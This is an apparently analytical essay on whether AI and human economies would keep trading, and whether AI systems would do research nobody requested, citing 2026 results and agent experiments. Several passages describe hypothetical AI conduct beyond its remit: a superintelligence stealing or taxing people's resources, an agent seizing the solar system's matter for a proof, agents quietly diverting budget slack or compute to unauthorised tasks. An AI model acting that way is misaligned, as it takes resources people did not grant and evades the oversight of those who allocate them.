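Some people who discuss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) online argue that the AI and human economies would trade less and less until they reached a "separation equilibrium". The AI economy would demand materials and computations that people have no use for, and it would work too fast and in ways too complicated for people to take part. People would go on buying food, care and company from each other. Space holds far more energy and metal than the Earth, so AI systems would have little reason to fight over the resources people need. Generations later, people's daily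 lives might look as they would have without superintelligence.

The weakest step is the claim that different wants lead to separation, because different wants are usually a reason to trade. A wheat farmer who loves wine and a wine grower who prefers bread can both gain from an exchange. Trade stops only if at least one side has nothing the other would give anything up to get, or if the expense and effort of arranging the exchange outweigh the gains.

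The argument also depends on where an AI economy starts. An asteroid may hold more metal than any mine on Earth, but an AI system built on Earth could reach the mine much more easily. Even if space eventually became the cheaper source, people would have to get through the period before that. Unusual goals also do not remove ordinary material needs. A mathematician with abstract interests still uses food, steel and electricity.

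### A model in which trade must double what a dollar buys

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, people avoid buying from AI systems because the money would not come back to them.

The simplest version has two agents, A and B, who may be people or AI systems. Each round, A spends a fraction $p$ of its money on B's products and the rest on things it makes for itself. B spends a fraction $q$ of its money on A's products. These fractions stay constant, as does the total amount of money, which is 1. After many rounds, the two agents' payments to each other must be equal, because otherwise one agent would still be accumulating money. A then holds a share $q/(p+q)$ of the money.

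A dollar spent on its own products gives A a utility of $a$, and a dollar spent on B's products gives it $b$. A's utility in each round is its money times what it gets per dollar:

$$V_A = \frac{q}{p+q}\,\bigl[\,p\,b + (1-p)\,a\,\bigr]$$

Buying more from B raises the second factor but lowers the first. Differentiating with respect to $p$ shows that A gains from buying more only if

$$q\,(b-a) > a$$

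The condition is easiest to meet when $q = 1$, meaning that B spends everything it has on A. Even then, $b$ must be more than $2a$. (If $b$ is exactly $2a$, A does equally well either way.) The same holds for B, so Cai and colleagues conclude that trade can occur only if it at least doubles what each side gets for a dollar.

Suppose the other side's products are 1.8 times as good ($a = 1$, $b = 1.8$) and B spends all its money on A.

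| Share of its money A spends on B | A's share of all money | A's utility per dollar | A's utility per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 91% | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A does best by buying nothing and collecting B's money. B faces the same choice, so it also buys nothing. Each then keeps its starting half of the money and gets 0.5 per round, although both would get 0.9 if they spent everything on each other.

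A gain of more than double does not guarantee trade either. Buying nothing is always an equilibrium, since anyone who buys from a partner that never buys back eventually runs out of money.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI systems and two humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI system than from either human. The AI systems have no reason to buy from the humans, so any money the humans spent on the AI systems' products would never come back to them. In every equilibrium, the two groups therefore do not trade with each other, and the humans gain nothing from the AI systems, however good their products are.

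The doubling rule depends heavily on the fixed spending fractions. If A and B agree to buy equal amounts from each other, then $p$ equals $q$, each side always holds half the money, and A's utility becomes $[\,p\,b + (1-p)\,a\,]/2$. This rises with $p$ whenever $b$ is larger than $a$, so a gain of 1.8 times, or even 1.01 times, is enough for full trade. The rule also depends on the agents caring only about the very long run. A person who valued this year more than the distant future might buy from an AI system despite the eventual loss of money.

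The assumption of a fixed money stock also matters, and Cai and colleagues suggest studying a growing stock in future work. If people spent 100 dollars a year on AI products, and the AI systems spent those dollars only among themselves, a central bank could issue another 100 dollars each year to keep the amount held by people constant. People would then be getting useful products in exchange for newly issued money, at least until the AI systems spent their savings on land.

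The most doubtful assumption is that a dollar always gives the same utility. It implies that a household that has lost half its money gets half as much from its own vegetable garden. But the vegetables grow as before, and if everyone in a town has half as much money, prices and wages there tend to fall. Lower wages also undermine the assumption that AI systems always offer more per dollar. If a person's wage halves, a dollar buys twice as much of that person's work, and at some wage an AI system might want to hire them.

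The model fits best where prices cannot adjust and nobody can issue new money, such as in a town that uses a national currency and has lost its outside customers. It is a weak forecast for whole economies.

### The case for continued trade

By the principle of comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up to do a task. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives the example of an AI system that provides 1,000 dollars of value in a one-hour medical appointment, compared with 200 dollars for a human doctor. If the same compute could do 2,000 dollars' worth of engineering, using it for the appointment would lose 1,000 dollars of value, so the human doctor keeps the job.

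The principle can also apply to an AI system that cares only about mathematics. Suppose its data centre has cooling pumps that need servicing, and that an hour of compute (with the robots it controls) and an hour of a person's time can produce the following amounts.

| One hour of | Theorems | Pumps serviced | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| A person's time | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the AI system services a pump itself, it uses a tenth of an hour of compute, enough to produce 10 theorems. If it instead gives a person a twentieth of an hour of compute to do the job, it has enough left over for 5 of those theorems. The person can use that compute to make 3 meals instead of the 2 they could make alone. Both gain, even though neither has any interest in what the other produces.

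If the AI system became a hundred times better at all three activities, the deal would still be worth 3 meals to the person, because they would receive less compute but each unit of it would produce more. But if it became a hundred times better only at servicing pumps, an hour of human help would save it a thousandth of an hour of compute, enough for only 0.06 meals, so the person would do better at home. The person's comparative advantage would then be in making meals, but the AI system has no use for them. Trade would also stop if explaining the job and checking the work took a tenth of an hour of compute, because the person's help would then save no compute overall.

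People may keep trading with machines and still not earn enough to live on. Suppose machines take most of the farmland, so that people can no longer grow food at home and an hour of compute produces 10 meals instead of 60. The person still benefits from the job, because half a meal is better than none. Korinek makes the general point in an interview, *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), that the theory predicts mutually beneficial exchange but doesn't predict that the terms will be good enough to make a living.

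Wages can fall a long way before trade stops. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates an economy in which the arrival of AI firms leaves all fourteen humans employed but lowers specialists' wages by 30 percent and coordinators' wages by 46 percent. People remain worth hiring only as long as their wages at least match what they could get elsewhere. People with land and tools might be able to turn to a zone without AI, but those with neither might have no alternative.

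Noahpinion's optimism also depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Compute is one, since human brains do not run on chips, but people and data centres both need energy and land. Horses' comparative advantage in pulling things did not save them from being replaced by engines, because their owners had better uses for the stables and labour that horses required. Noahpinion therefore favours laws to keep data centres from taking too much energy and land. Such laws would do more for people's incomes than comparative advantage can.

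### When an AI system could simply take what it wants

Trade also requires the stronger side to prefer buying to taking. The economist Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and can either buy or steal the zinc it wants from the people who own it.

If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the superintelligence buys their zinc instead of taking it. Cases where it is too strong to punish are harder. If rival superintelligences exist and people can move their mines to a rival's territory, it may take only part of the zinc so that they stay. If people have nowhere to go, it may still prefer taxing them every year to taking everything at once, because people who lose everything stop producing much.

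The condition is the same in both cases. Let $S$ be what the superintelligence gets from taking everything now, $s$ what it gets in each later period after doing so, and $T$ what it gets each period if it takes only part. It holds back if

$$\delta\,(S - s) \ge S - T$$

where $\delta$ is the value it puts on the next period relative to the present one. With $S = 100$, $T = 30$ and $s = 5$, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

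However, the model assumes that $T$ is larger than $s$, meaning that the superintelligence gets more from taxing living people than from what remains after it has robbed them. If robots could run the mines and produce 40 per period, $s$ would be 40, and no amount of patience would make a tax of 30 worthwhile. Thompson thinks people would remain useful because of comparative advantage, since a superintelligence would have more valuable work to do than mining zinc. This argument is no stronger than the case for continued trade, and it weakens as robots become cheaper.

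In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence has a single chance to take from people and no stake in their future. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, so that there is little to steal. A superintelligence that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance. It does so if

$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}$$

where $E$ is its gain from trade, $I$ is what it gets by ignoring people and doing something else, and $\beta$ measures its patience over the time between payment and delivery. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 6, a $\beta$ of 0.6 is enough. If ignoring people is worth 9.5, $\beta$ must be at least 0.95.

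When the condition fails, the result is disengagement, and the superintelligence ignores people. They are worse off than in the separation equilibrium, where people keep a full economy of their own. Thompson's people deliberately stay poor because a surplus would attract theft. The model's way out is payment in advance, but it leaves out the cost of producing the zinc. People in the model keep their side of the bargain because they would lose what little they have by breaking it. If producing the zinc cost more than that, they would take the payment and produce nothing, so the superintelligence would have no reason to pay.

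Thompson adds that a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal but could still cause harm, for example through pollution. People might then pay it to stop, but a system that needs nothing from them would be hard to bribe. Even without trade, one economy could therefore still affect the other through waste heat, pollution and land use.

### Research results after trade stops

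Knowledge is non-rival, so it could pass between AI systems and humans without a sale. For example, a town that had banned AI could run the new 3-SAT algorithm on an ordinary computer.

If people stopped trading with AI systems, published AI research could still speed up their economic growth. Suppose people's own research raises productive knowledge by 1 percent a year. In the simple growth model, output per worker is then 2.1 times as high after 50 years. If published AI results raise that rate to 2 percent, output per worker is 4.4 times as high. Recorded imports from the AI economy would be zero in both cases.

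Free research results would also strengthen Restrepo's guarantee, because people in a zone without AGI could use the new knowledge along with the old methods. If it made them 20 percent more productive, the floor on average wages would rise by 20 percent, provided that land and equipment cost no more than before.

The relevance of AI research to people would matter less after disengagement than it does in a shared economy, where the research has to make up for the compute it takes from people. Once trade stopped, people could not use that compute anyway, so they would be better off even if only one AI result in a thousand helped them, unless the research used energy or land they needed.

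All of this requires AI systems to publish their results in a form people can understand. With no human customers, they would have little to gain from secrecy, but also little reason to write for people or study questions that matter to them. People could pay for explanations if they still had something of value to the AI systems, but the two economies would then be trading again.

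## Would AI systems do research that nobody asked for?

The four positions disagree about where demand for unpriced AI research would come from. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics and computer science, and nobody bought the results. These cases are useful for examining who asks for such research.

### Who asked for the 2026 results

The best-documented case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven questions, each with a $1 million prize. They had been training a new model for four days and wanted to see how good it was, so they set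 it to work on every prize problem still open. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found that the equations can break down.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair. Staff gave some groups of agents versions of the question that would lead to a proof and gave other groups versions that would lead to a disproof. When one group solved an easier, related problem, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to this one and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

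The agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output on all the problems together, including about 130 billion on the Navier–Stokes problem. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at $50 per million tokens, the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million. The internal model may have been cheaper or more expensive to run, but OpenAI executives gave a similar figure, "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, which would have covered about 15 percent of the $6.5 million.

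OpenAI spent that much on a theorem it cannot sell because it was testing a model and showing it off. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI's stated goal in publishing was to report how far its models had come. It can hardly have expected quick income from better aircraft or weather forecasts. Practical uses may be years away, if they ever arrive, as Kovac points out in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* This is still human demand, but it is positional, meaning that rivals spend money to be first.

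The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis cost far less. Anthropic's successful run comes to 700 dollars at the same price. But the cost of successful runs understates the cost of such research, because people pay for the failures too. Three weeks before OpenAI announced its own refutation, it had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems given to it. If all 372 came from one list, that list had more than 3,700 problems. If every attempt cost 700 dollars, each solved problem would have cost at least 7,000 dollars.

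Somebody must also have compiled the list behind Fortnow's figure. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, and computer scientists had used it ever since to argue that other problems were hard.

The refutation gave people an answer to a question they had been asking for 27 years. Nobody funded it to get faster software. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

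Some experts also gave up weeks of work for the theorem, so they clearly wanted it, even though no market price reflects this. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand and check the proof, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI did not pay them. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the group produced a clearer one before the release. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

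OpenAI also gives a reason unrelated to its rivals. *Our new blog for science* describes faster scientific discovery as one of the most effective ways to pursue the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The same spending currently serves both the mission and the company's marketing, so we can't infer from it which matters more. We would learn more if OpenAI kept paying for AI proofs after they stopped impressing customers and investors.

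### Working alone and choosing the goal

An AI system can find a proof without help and still be working on someone else's question. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had Claude write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Claude worked for eleven days, largely on its own. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was one line, the statement of the theorem. Claude wrote all the intermediate statements, so it chose many smaller goals as it worked towards proving the theorem the team had given it.

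"No human input" in the account of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm likewise describes how the model found the algorithm. It doesn't specify who started the run or why, which is the information a growth model requires. If a person picked the problem, human demand determined how the compute was used, however little the person did afterwards.

Two results on the Riemann hypothesis fall at different points on this scale. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof developed with Claude, the company's AI model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since student days and guided the search, but credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In this case, a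 person chose the goal and much of the approach.

The earlier result comes closer to research that nobody requested. According to Anthropic, its employee Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it did prove that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 percent. Nobody had asked for this partial result, and Claude also volunteered to write it up as a paper. The run used 31 million tokens, which would cost about 1,550 dollars at the price used above.

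I would not take this as a sign of an appetite for mathematics, though. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner had to prompt it to try again. After that, Sumner's contribution was mostly messages such as "keep going". A system with a strong drive to find things out should not have needed them. (Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical because its training text describes such problems as very hard. That would explain the reluctance, but it would also mean that any drive was weak enough for a little discouraging text to outweigh it.)

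### Knowledge as a means to other goals

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as more resources and better ways of using them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Better knowledge and technology help with almost any goal, so a capable system should pursue them without anyone telling it to.

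Suppose a system has 1,000 hours of compute for planning delivery routes. It could first spend 100 hours looking for a better method, with a one-in-five chance of finding one that makes every later hour 30 percent more productive. On average, the remaining 900 hours would then do the work of 954, so the system would do better to skip the search. If it had 10,000 hours, the remaining 9,900 would do the work of about 10,500, and the search would be worthwhile. The break-even point is just under 1,800 hours. The more compute a system controls, the more research it should do before starting its task.

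That is a good argument that AI systems will do a lot of research, but most of it would serve market demand. For example, a better routing method serves human demand if customers pay for the deliveries. The argument also implies that a system will study what helps with its goal, which gives a delivery system no reason to classify algebraic objects.

Either of two further assumptions can turn useful research into research that people never wanted. The first is that the system's final goal is not a human goal, so everything it learns serves that other goal. The second is that people gave the system its goal but set no limit on the resources it may use. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) retells Bostrom's example of the second case in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Someone asks an AI agent to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the agent turns the solar system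 into computing hardware to improve its chances. Nobody wanted that much research on the hypothesis, even though a person asked for the proof. In Restrepo's model with a third use of compute, the share lost to people, $n$, would be close to 1.

Because of this history, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the November proof a long-predicted warning sign of dangerous AI. The proof is a sign of ability, but it is not evidence that an AI system would seize compute to find a proof, since Alpöge picked the problem and the agents used computers that their owners had given them.

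### Curiosity as a reward

A system could also value knowledge for its own sake if its developers trained it to. Since the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed giving learning systems a reward for curiosity. In one version, the reward is the progress a system makes in compressing what it has observed:

$$r = \ell_{\text{before}} - \ell_{\text{after}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits the system needs to store its observations, before and after it learns something. Suppose it has stored a list of 1,000 numbers in 10,000 bits and then finds a rule that generates them all and takes only 400. Its reward is 9,600. Going over the same list again earns nothing, because there is nothing left to compress. A list of random digits earns nothing either. (If the reward were for surprise instead, the system could collect it forever by watching static on a screen.)

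This reward favours patterns that the system has not yet found but can find, whether or not anyone wants them. Of all the arguments that AI systems would do research on their own account, this one applies most directly to theorems nobody asked for, because the system does not need a further use for what it learns.

The weak point of this argument is that developers may not build many such systems. They have used curiosity rewards mainly to help systems explore when other rewards are rare, as in video games. Large language models learn mostly by predicting text and then from rewards for good answers and finished tasks. A developer who did add a curiosity reward would also decide how much it counts. If a finished task earns 100 points and each bit of compression earns 0.001, the list of numbers is worth 9.6 points. A system with a customer waiting should then leave the list alone, though it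 might still work on it when it has no customers.

Ordinary training could produce something like curiosity by accident. A model rewarded for millions of correct proofs may keep some tendency to look for proofs that nobody requested, though this is a guess.

### The case that systems do what training rewards

Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, take the opposite view. They argue that an AI agent's needs are whatever its objective function expresses, and that developers write objective functions to serve people. They expect most agents to act as proxies for a person or an organisation, with the owner deciding when an agent runs, how much energy it gets and when to shut it down. Yang and Zhai think agents that pursue their own survival are possible but will stay rare, because such agents are risky and of little use to potential customers.

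The economic half of this argument is persuasive, because an agent that spent half its time on topology would lose its customers to one that did not. The 2026 results fit the same pattern, since in every case where we know who set the goals, the systems worked on problems that people gave them.

The claim about objective functions is weaker. Training rewards a system's behaviour in the situations that come up in training, and two systems with the same score can behave differently elsewhere. Pinter's model of agents that divert compute to an unauthorised task starts from a gap between what training rewards and what a system does. Yang and Zhai also expect future agents to get only broad instructions, such as to improve social welfare. The agents would devise their own sub-goals, decide how to judge their performance, and seek resources and feedback from their surroundings. Such an agent could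 justify doing a great deal of pure mathematics as consistent with its instructions.

So the view that AI systems do as they are told answers the question only when someone has given them instructions. Researchers have therefore tried running them without any.

### Agents with no task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google as agents, three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's final output from each cycle became its input for the next. Agents could store notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just replied. Their prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want."

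In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

One of the projects was a small piece of research that nobody had requested. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model started with how ants find food. Ants leave a scent that attracts other ants to good routes, and programmers have copied the idea in search algorithms. The agent added a "negative" scent that repels, wrote out the algorithm, analysed a two-route version, and planned a test in a simulated grid. It could not run code, so in the last cycle it checked its program by reasoning through it and found four bugs.

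A Gemini agent's project on its own behaviour made less progress. The agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about complex systems, but it read its own notes instead. It then decided to predict only the general type of action.

The choice of activity depended on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's two models produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. If the seven project runs had been spread at random among the 18, the chance that two of the models would have projects in all six of their runs would have been about 1 in 180. But the models also ran with different output length limits and randomness settings, so training may not explain the whole difference. Grok 4's runs each fell into a different group, even with its randomness set to zero. That result makes Yang and Zhai's claim that access to a model's parameters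 makes its decisions largely predictable look too strong.

These results do not show that models do research when left alone. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was following an instruction. The agent could not stop, because the software started a new cycle as soon as the last one ended. It had only a memory and a message box, so it could do little except think and write. The prompt also described cycles, memories and the absence of a task, which made the agent itself an obvious subject to think and write about.

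The operator also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. In a Claude Opus run, the agent moved from loose philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator challenged one of the analogies.

Szeider attributes the behaviour mainly to the human text the models learned from, which includes many project plans and many stories of machines that wake up and wonder what they are. What the models write about themselves is a poor guide to whether they have conscious experience. When Szeider had all six models rate the 18 runs for signs of it on a scale from 1 to 10, the same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

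A better test would vary the prompt. One version could leave out the word "exploration", another could let the agent end the run, and a third could offer it paid work, entertainment or silence along with research. If agents still chose research in most versions, the wording would be unlikely to explain the preference. Repeating the runs with the far stronger models of 2026 would also help.

No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the end. Omohundro argued that systems with goals will seek more resources, so this is slight evidence against his argument, at least for 2025 models with ten cycles and nothing to gain.

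### Agents that have to earn their energy

The agents in *AI Agent Economics*, published in August 2026, had to spend energy on computing, which Szeider's agents could use for free. Each simulated world had six identical agents, running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 every time it called the model. An agent that ran out of energy was eliminated. Agents could create new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and there were just three puzzles a day for all six agents.

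The agents could vote, talk, give each other energy and work on the puzzles, and the researchers did not tell them how to behave towards one another. In the 12 main worlds, they made 86 transfers of energy, some of which kept another agent running, although two worlds had none. In a separate world with no puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but transferred no energy, even though they had some to give. That was a single run, so it is only weak evidence that trade among agents depends on having something to produce.

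The agents' energy budgets are more relevant to unrequested research than their trade is. Agents in the 12 main worlds solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units of energy over a combined 791 days of life. That is about 1.2 units a day, well under half of the daily charge, and they lasted 11 days on average. Agents earning this little have no energy to spare for mathematics. The set-up also offered no research to spend energy on, so we can't infer from the absence of research what richer agents would do.

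The researchers also tested how much their own wording mattered. Removing the instruction to survive hardly changed how often agents helped each other, and agents still competed for office when neutral symbols replaced the political words. But transfers dropped sharply when energy was purely symbolic, so that running out had no consequences. Across four such worlds there was 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy was real.

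The agents in the symbolic worlds still competed for puzzles, although the rewards no longer bought them anything. Over 100 simulated days, they held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of access to work. This was the closest the experiment came to showing effort without a material motive. The agents more likely kept seeking tasks because developers had trained them to complete tasks than because they liked solving problems, particularly since their world offered little to do besides elections and puzzles.

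### Choosing between tasks

Developers can also test preferences directly by offering a model two tasks and recording which one it does. Anthropic ran tests like this for its 2025 welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, and the model tended to avoid harmful tasks. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so we would expect this result if preferences come straight from training.

A test of this kind can only rank tasks that somebody else has chosen. A model that picks a geometry proof over a tax form may never start a geometry proof when nobody mentions one. The ranking may also change with the test's wording, a problem that Hadfield and Koh's review raises about language models' preferences in general.

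Most of all, models in these tests usually give up nothing by choosing one task over another. Suppose a model picks the proof over summarising emails 90 percent of the time when either is fine, but only 2 percent of the time when picking the proof means a customer's emails go unsummarised. The second figure is the one that matters for $n$. Both numbers are invented, but they show how a strong preference in a test could go with almost no diversion in practice. Developers could measure the second figure by adding a drawback to each choice and increasing it until the model switches.

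### From a preference to a budget

Yang and Zhai distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent has autonomy as a capability if it can make good decisions with little supervision, and autonomy as a right if someone has authorised it to allocate resources. The results of 2026 show a lot of autonomy as a capability but very little as a right. OpenAI's 10,000 agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but staff isolated and monitored them and decided which problem got the compute.

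The two kinds of evidence also involve very different sums. The model that wrote the most in Szeider's experiment produced about 83,000 characters per run, or roughly 20,000 tokens. At the price used for the Navier–Stokes work, those tokens would cost about a dollar, while the work itself cost 6.5 million times as much. People will let an agent spend a dollar as it likes. To direct millions of dollars of compute toward what it prefers, an AI system would have to own the compute, take it, or use slack in a budget that people had given it for another purpose.

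Slack seems the most likely of these in the near future, because nobody has to change the law or lose control of a data centre. Suppose a company gives its agents 300 billion tokens to work on important open problems, and the agents spend 5 percent of them on questions that only they find interesting. That is 15 billion tokens, or 750,000 dollars, enough for about a thousand runs like the one that found the 3-SAT algorithm. The company might not notice, since good mathematicians also pursue unrelated questions and sometimes find something useful.

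This research would still be a small share of the economy. If a tenth of the world's compute were used under instructions this loose, $n$ would be 0.5 percent. In Restrepo's model with $\beta = 2$, long-run output would then be about 0.75 percent lower if all the extra research were useless. Even if all the world's compute were used this way, $n$ would be only 5 percent. To reach the 20 percent used in the earlier examples, owners would have to tolerate four times as much slack everywhere, or AI systems would need compute that they did not have to account for using.

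## Can research raise productivity if few people check or use it?

A research result adds to productive knowledge only after someone has checked it, found a use for it and built that use into a product or method. If AI systems doing research on their own account produced a hundred times as many results, but the number of people checking and applying them stayed the same, most of the results might go unused.

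### How one slow step limits the rest

Aghion and colleagues analyse this kind of problem with a "weak link" production function, in which plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. Such inputs are called complements. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is below 1.

Let $R$ be research and let $U$ be use, meaning all the work of checking results and applying them. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the new productive knowledge that comes out each year is

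$$P = \frac{2RU}{R+U}$$

When $R$ and $U$ are both 1, $P$ is 1. If $U$ stays at 1, ten times as much research raises $P$ to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount of research can raise it above 2. With other elasticities, this limit is different or doesn't exist.

| Elasticity of substitution | $P$ with 10 times the research | $P$ with 100 times | $P$ with unlimited research |
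|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Even doubling $P$ may not do much in the long run. With $\beta = 2$, as before, a lasting doubling eventually raises productive knowledge by only 41 percent, and at an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited research could not raise it by more than that.

Once research is plentiful, checking and applying it become far more valuable. With $R$ at 100 and $U$ at 1, a little more use adds 10,000 times as much as the same amount of extra research, and research's share of the total value falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. Aghion and colleagues connect this to the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Sectors that become very productive, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, and growth then depends on whatever is essential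 but hard to improve.

The ceiling of 2 applies when nobody changes jobs. If AI took over all the research and the human researchers moved to checking and applying results, $U$ would rise to 2 and the ceiling to 4.

### Weak links inside research

Research itself has many steps, and some of them may hold up the others. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that spends a fixed budget on tasks for people and tasks for machines. Jones sets the elasticity at 0.5 in most examples because an earlier study found a median of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at how different people's contributions combine, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

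Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also asks, as an informal test, whether progress exploded when machines became vastly better at one important task. A computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. One reason, according to Jones, is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

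The next table shows the largest possible speed-up in Benjamin Jones's model if machines became infinitely good at every task they do. Machines account for a third of research spending at the start.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does a few of them. The first row also overstates the speed-up from AI, because "machines" here include microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other equipment doesn't improve, the largest possible speed-up is 1.44 times.

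Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a similar pattern in the history of the whole US economy. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines for already automated tasks, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. They project annual growth of only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the entire economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060 in their projections, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

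Disagreement about these projections is mostly about timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario that Charles Jones presents, because it expects automation sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider split between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Someone who expects AI to do every step within a few years can accept the weak-link argument and still predict explosive growth.

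### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues think that checking will be the step that lags behind. They compare two costs for each task, the cost of having AI do it and the cost of having a person verify the result:

$$c_A = \frac{i}{K} \qquad\qquad c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

In the first formula, $i$ is the difficulty of the task on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K$ is the compute and knowledge available to AI. In the second, $w$ is an expert's wage, $t$ is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and $S$ is the expert's experience. Firms give a task to AI when $c_A$ is below the wage, and they pay for a check when $c_H$ is below $B$, the most they will spend on one.

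More compute lowers the cost of doing each task but doesn't change the cost of checking it. For example, if the wage is 0.5 and $K$ is 1, AI does the easiest half of all tasks. Suppose people can afford to check 30 percent of tasks. If $K$ doubles, AI does every task, and the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens from 20 to 70 percentage points.

Checking could become more expensive. Experts learn to recognise bad work by doing routine tasks when they are young, and firms are giving those tasks to AI. In a simplified version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend practising and fades at a constant rate. If practice time permanently halved, experience would eventually halve too, and each check would cost twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost practice with simulations, along with better tools for monitoring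 AI and laws that make firms liable for its mistakes.

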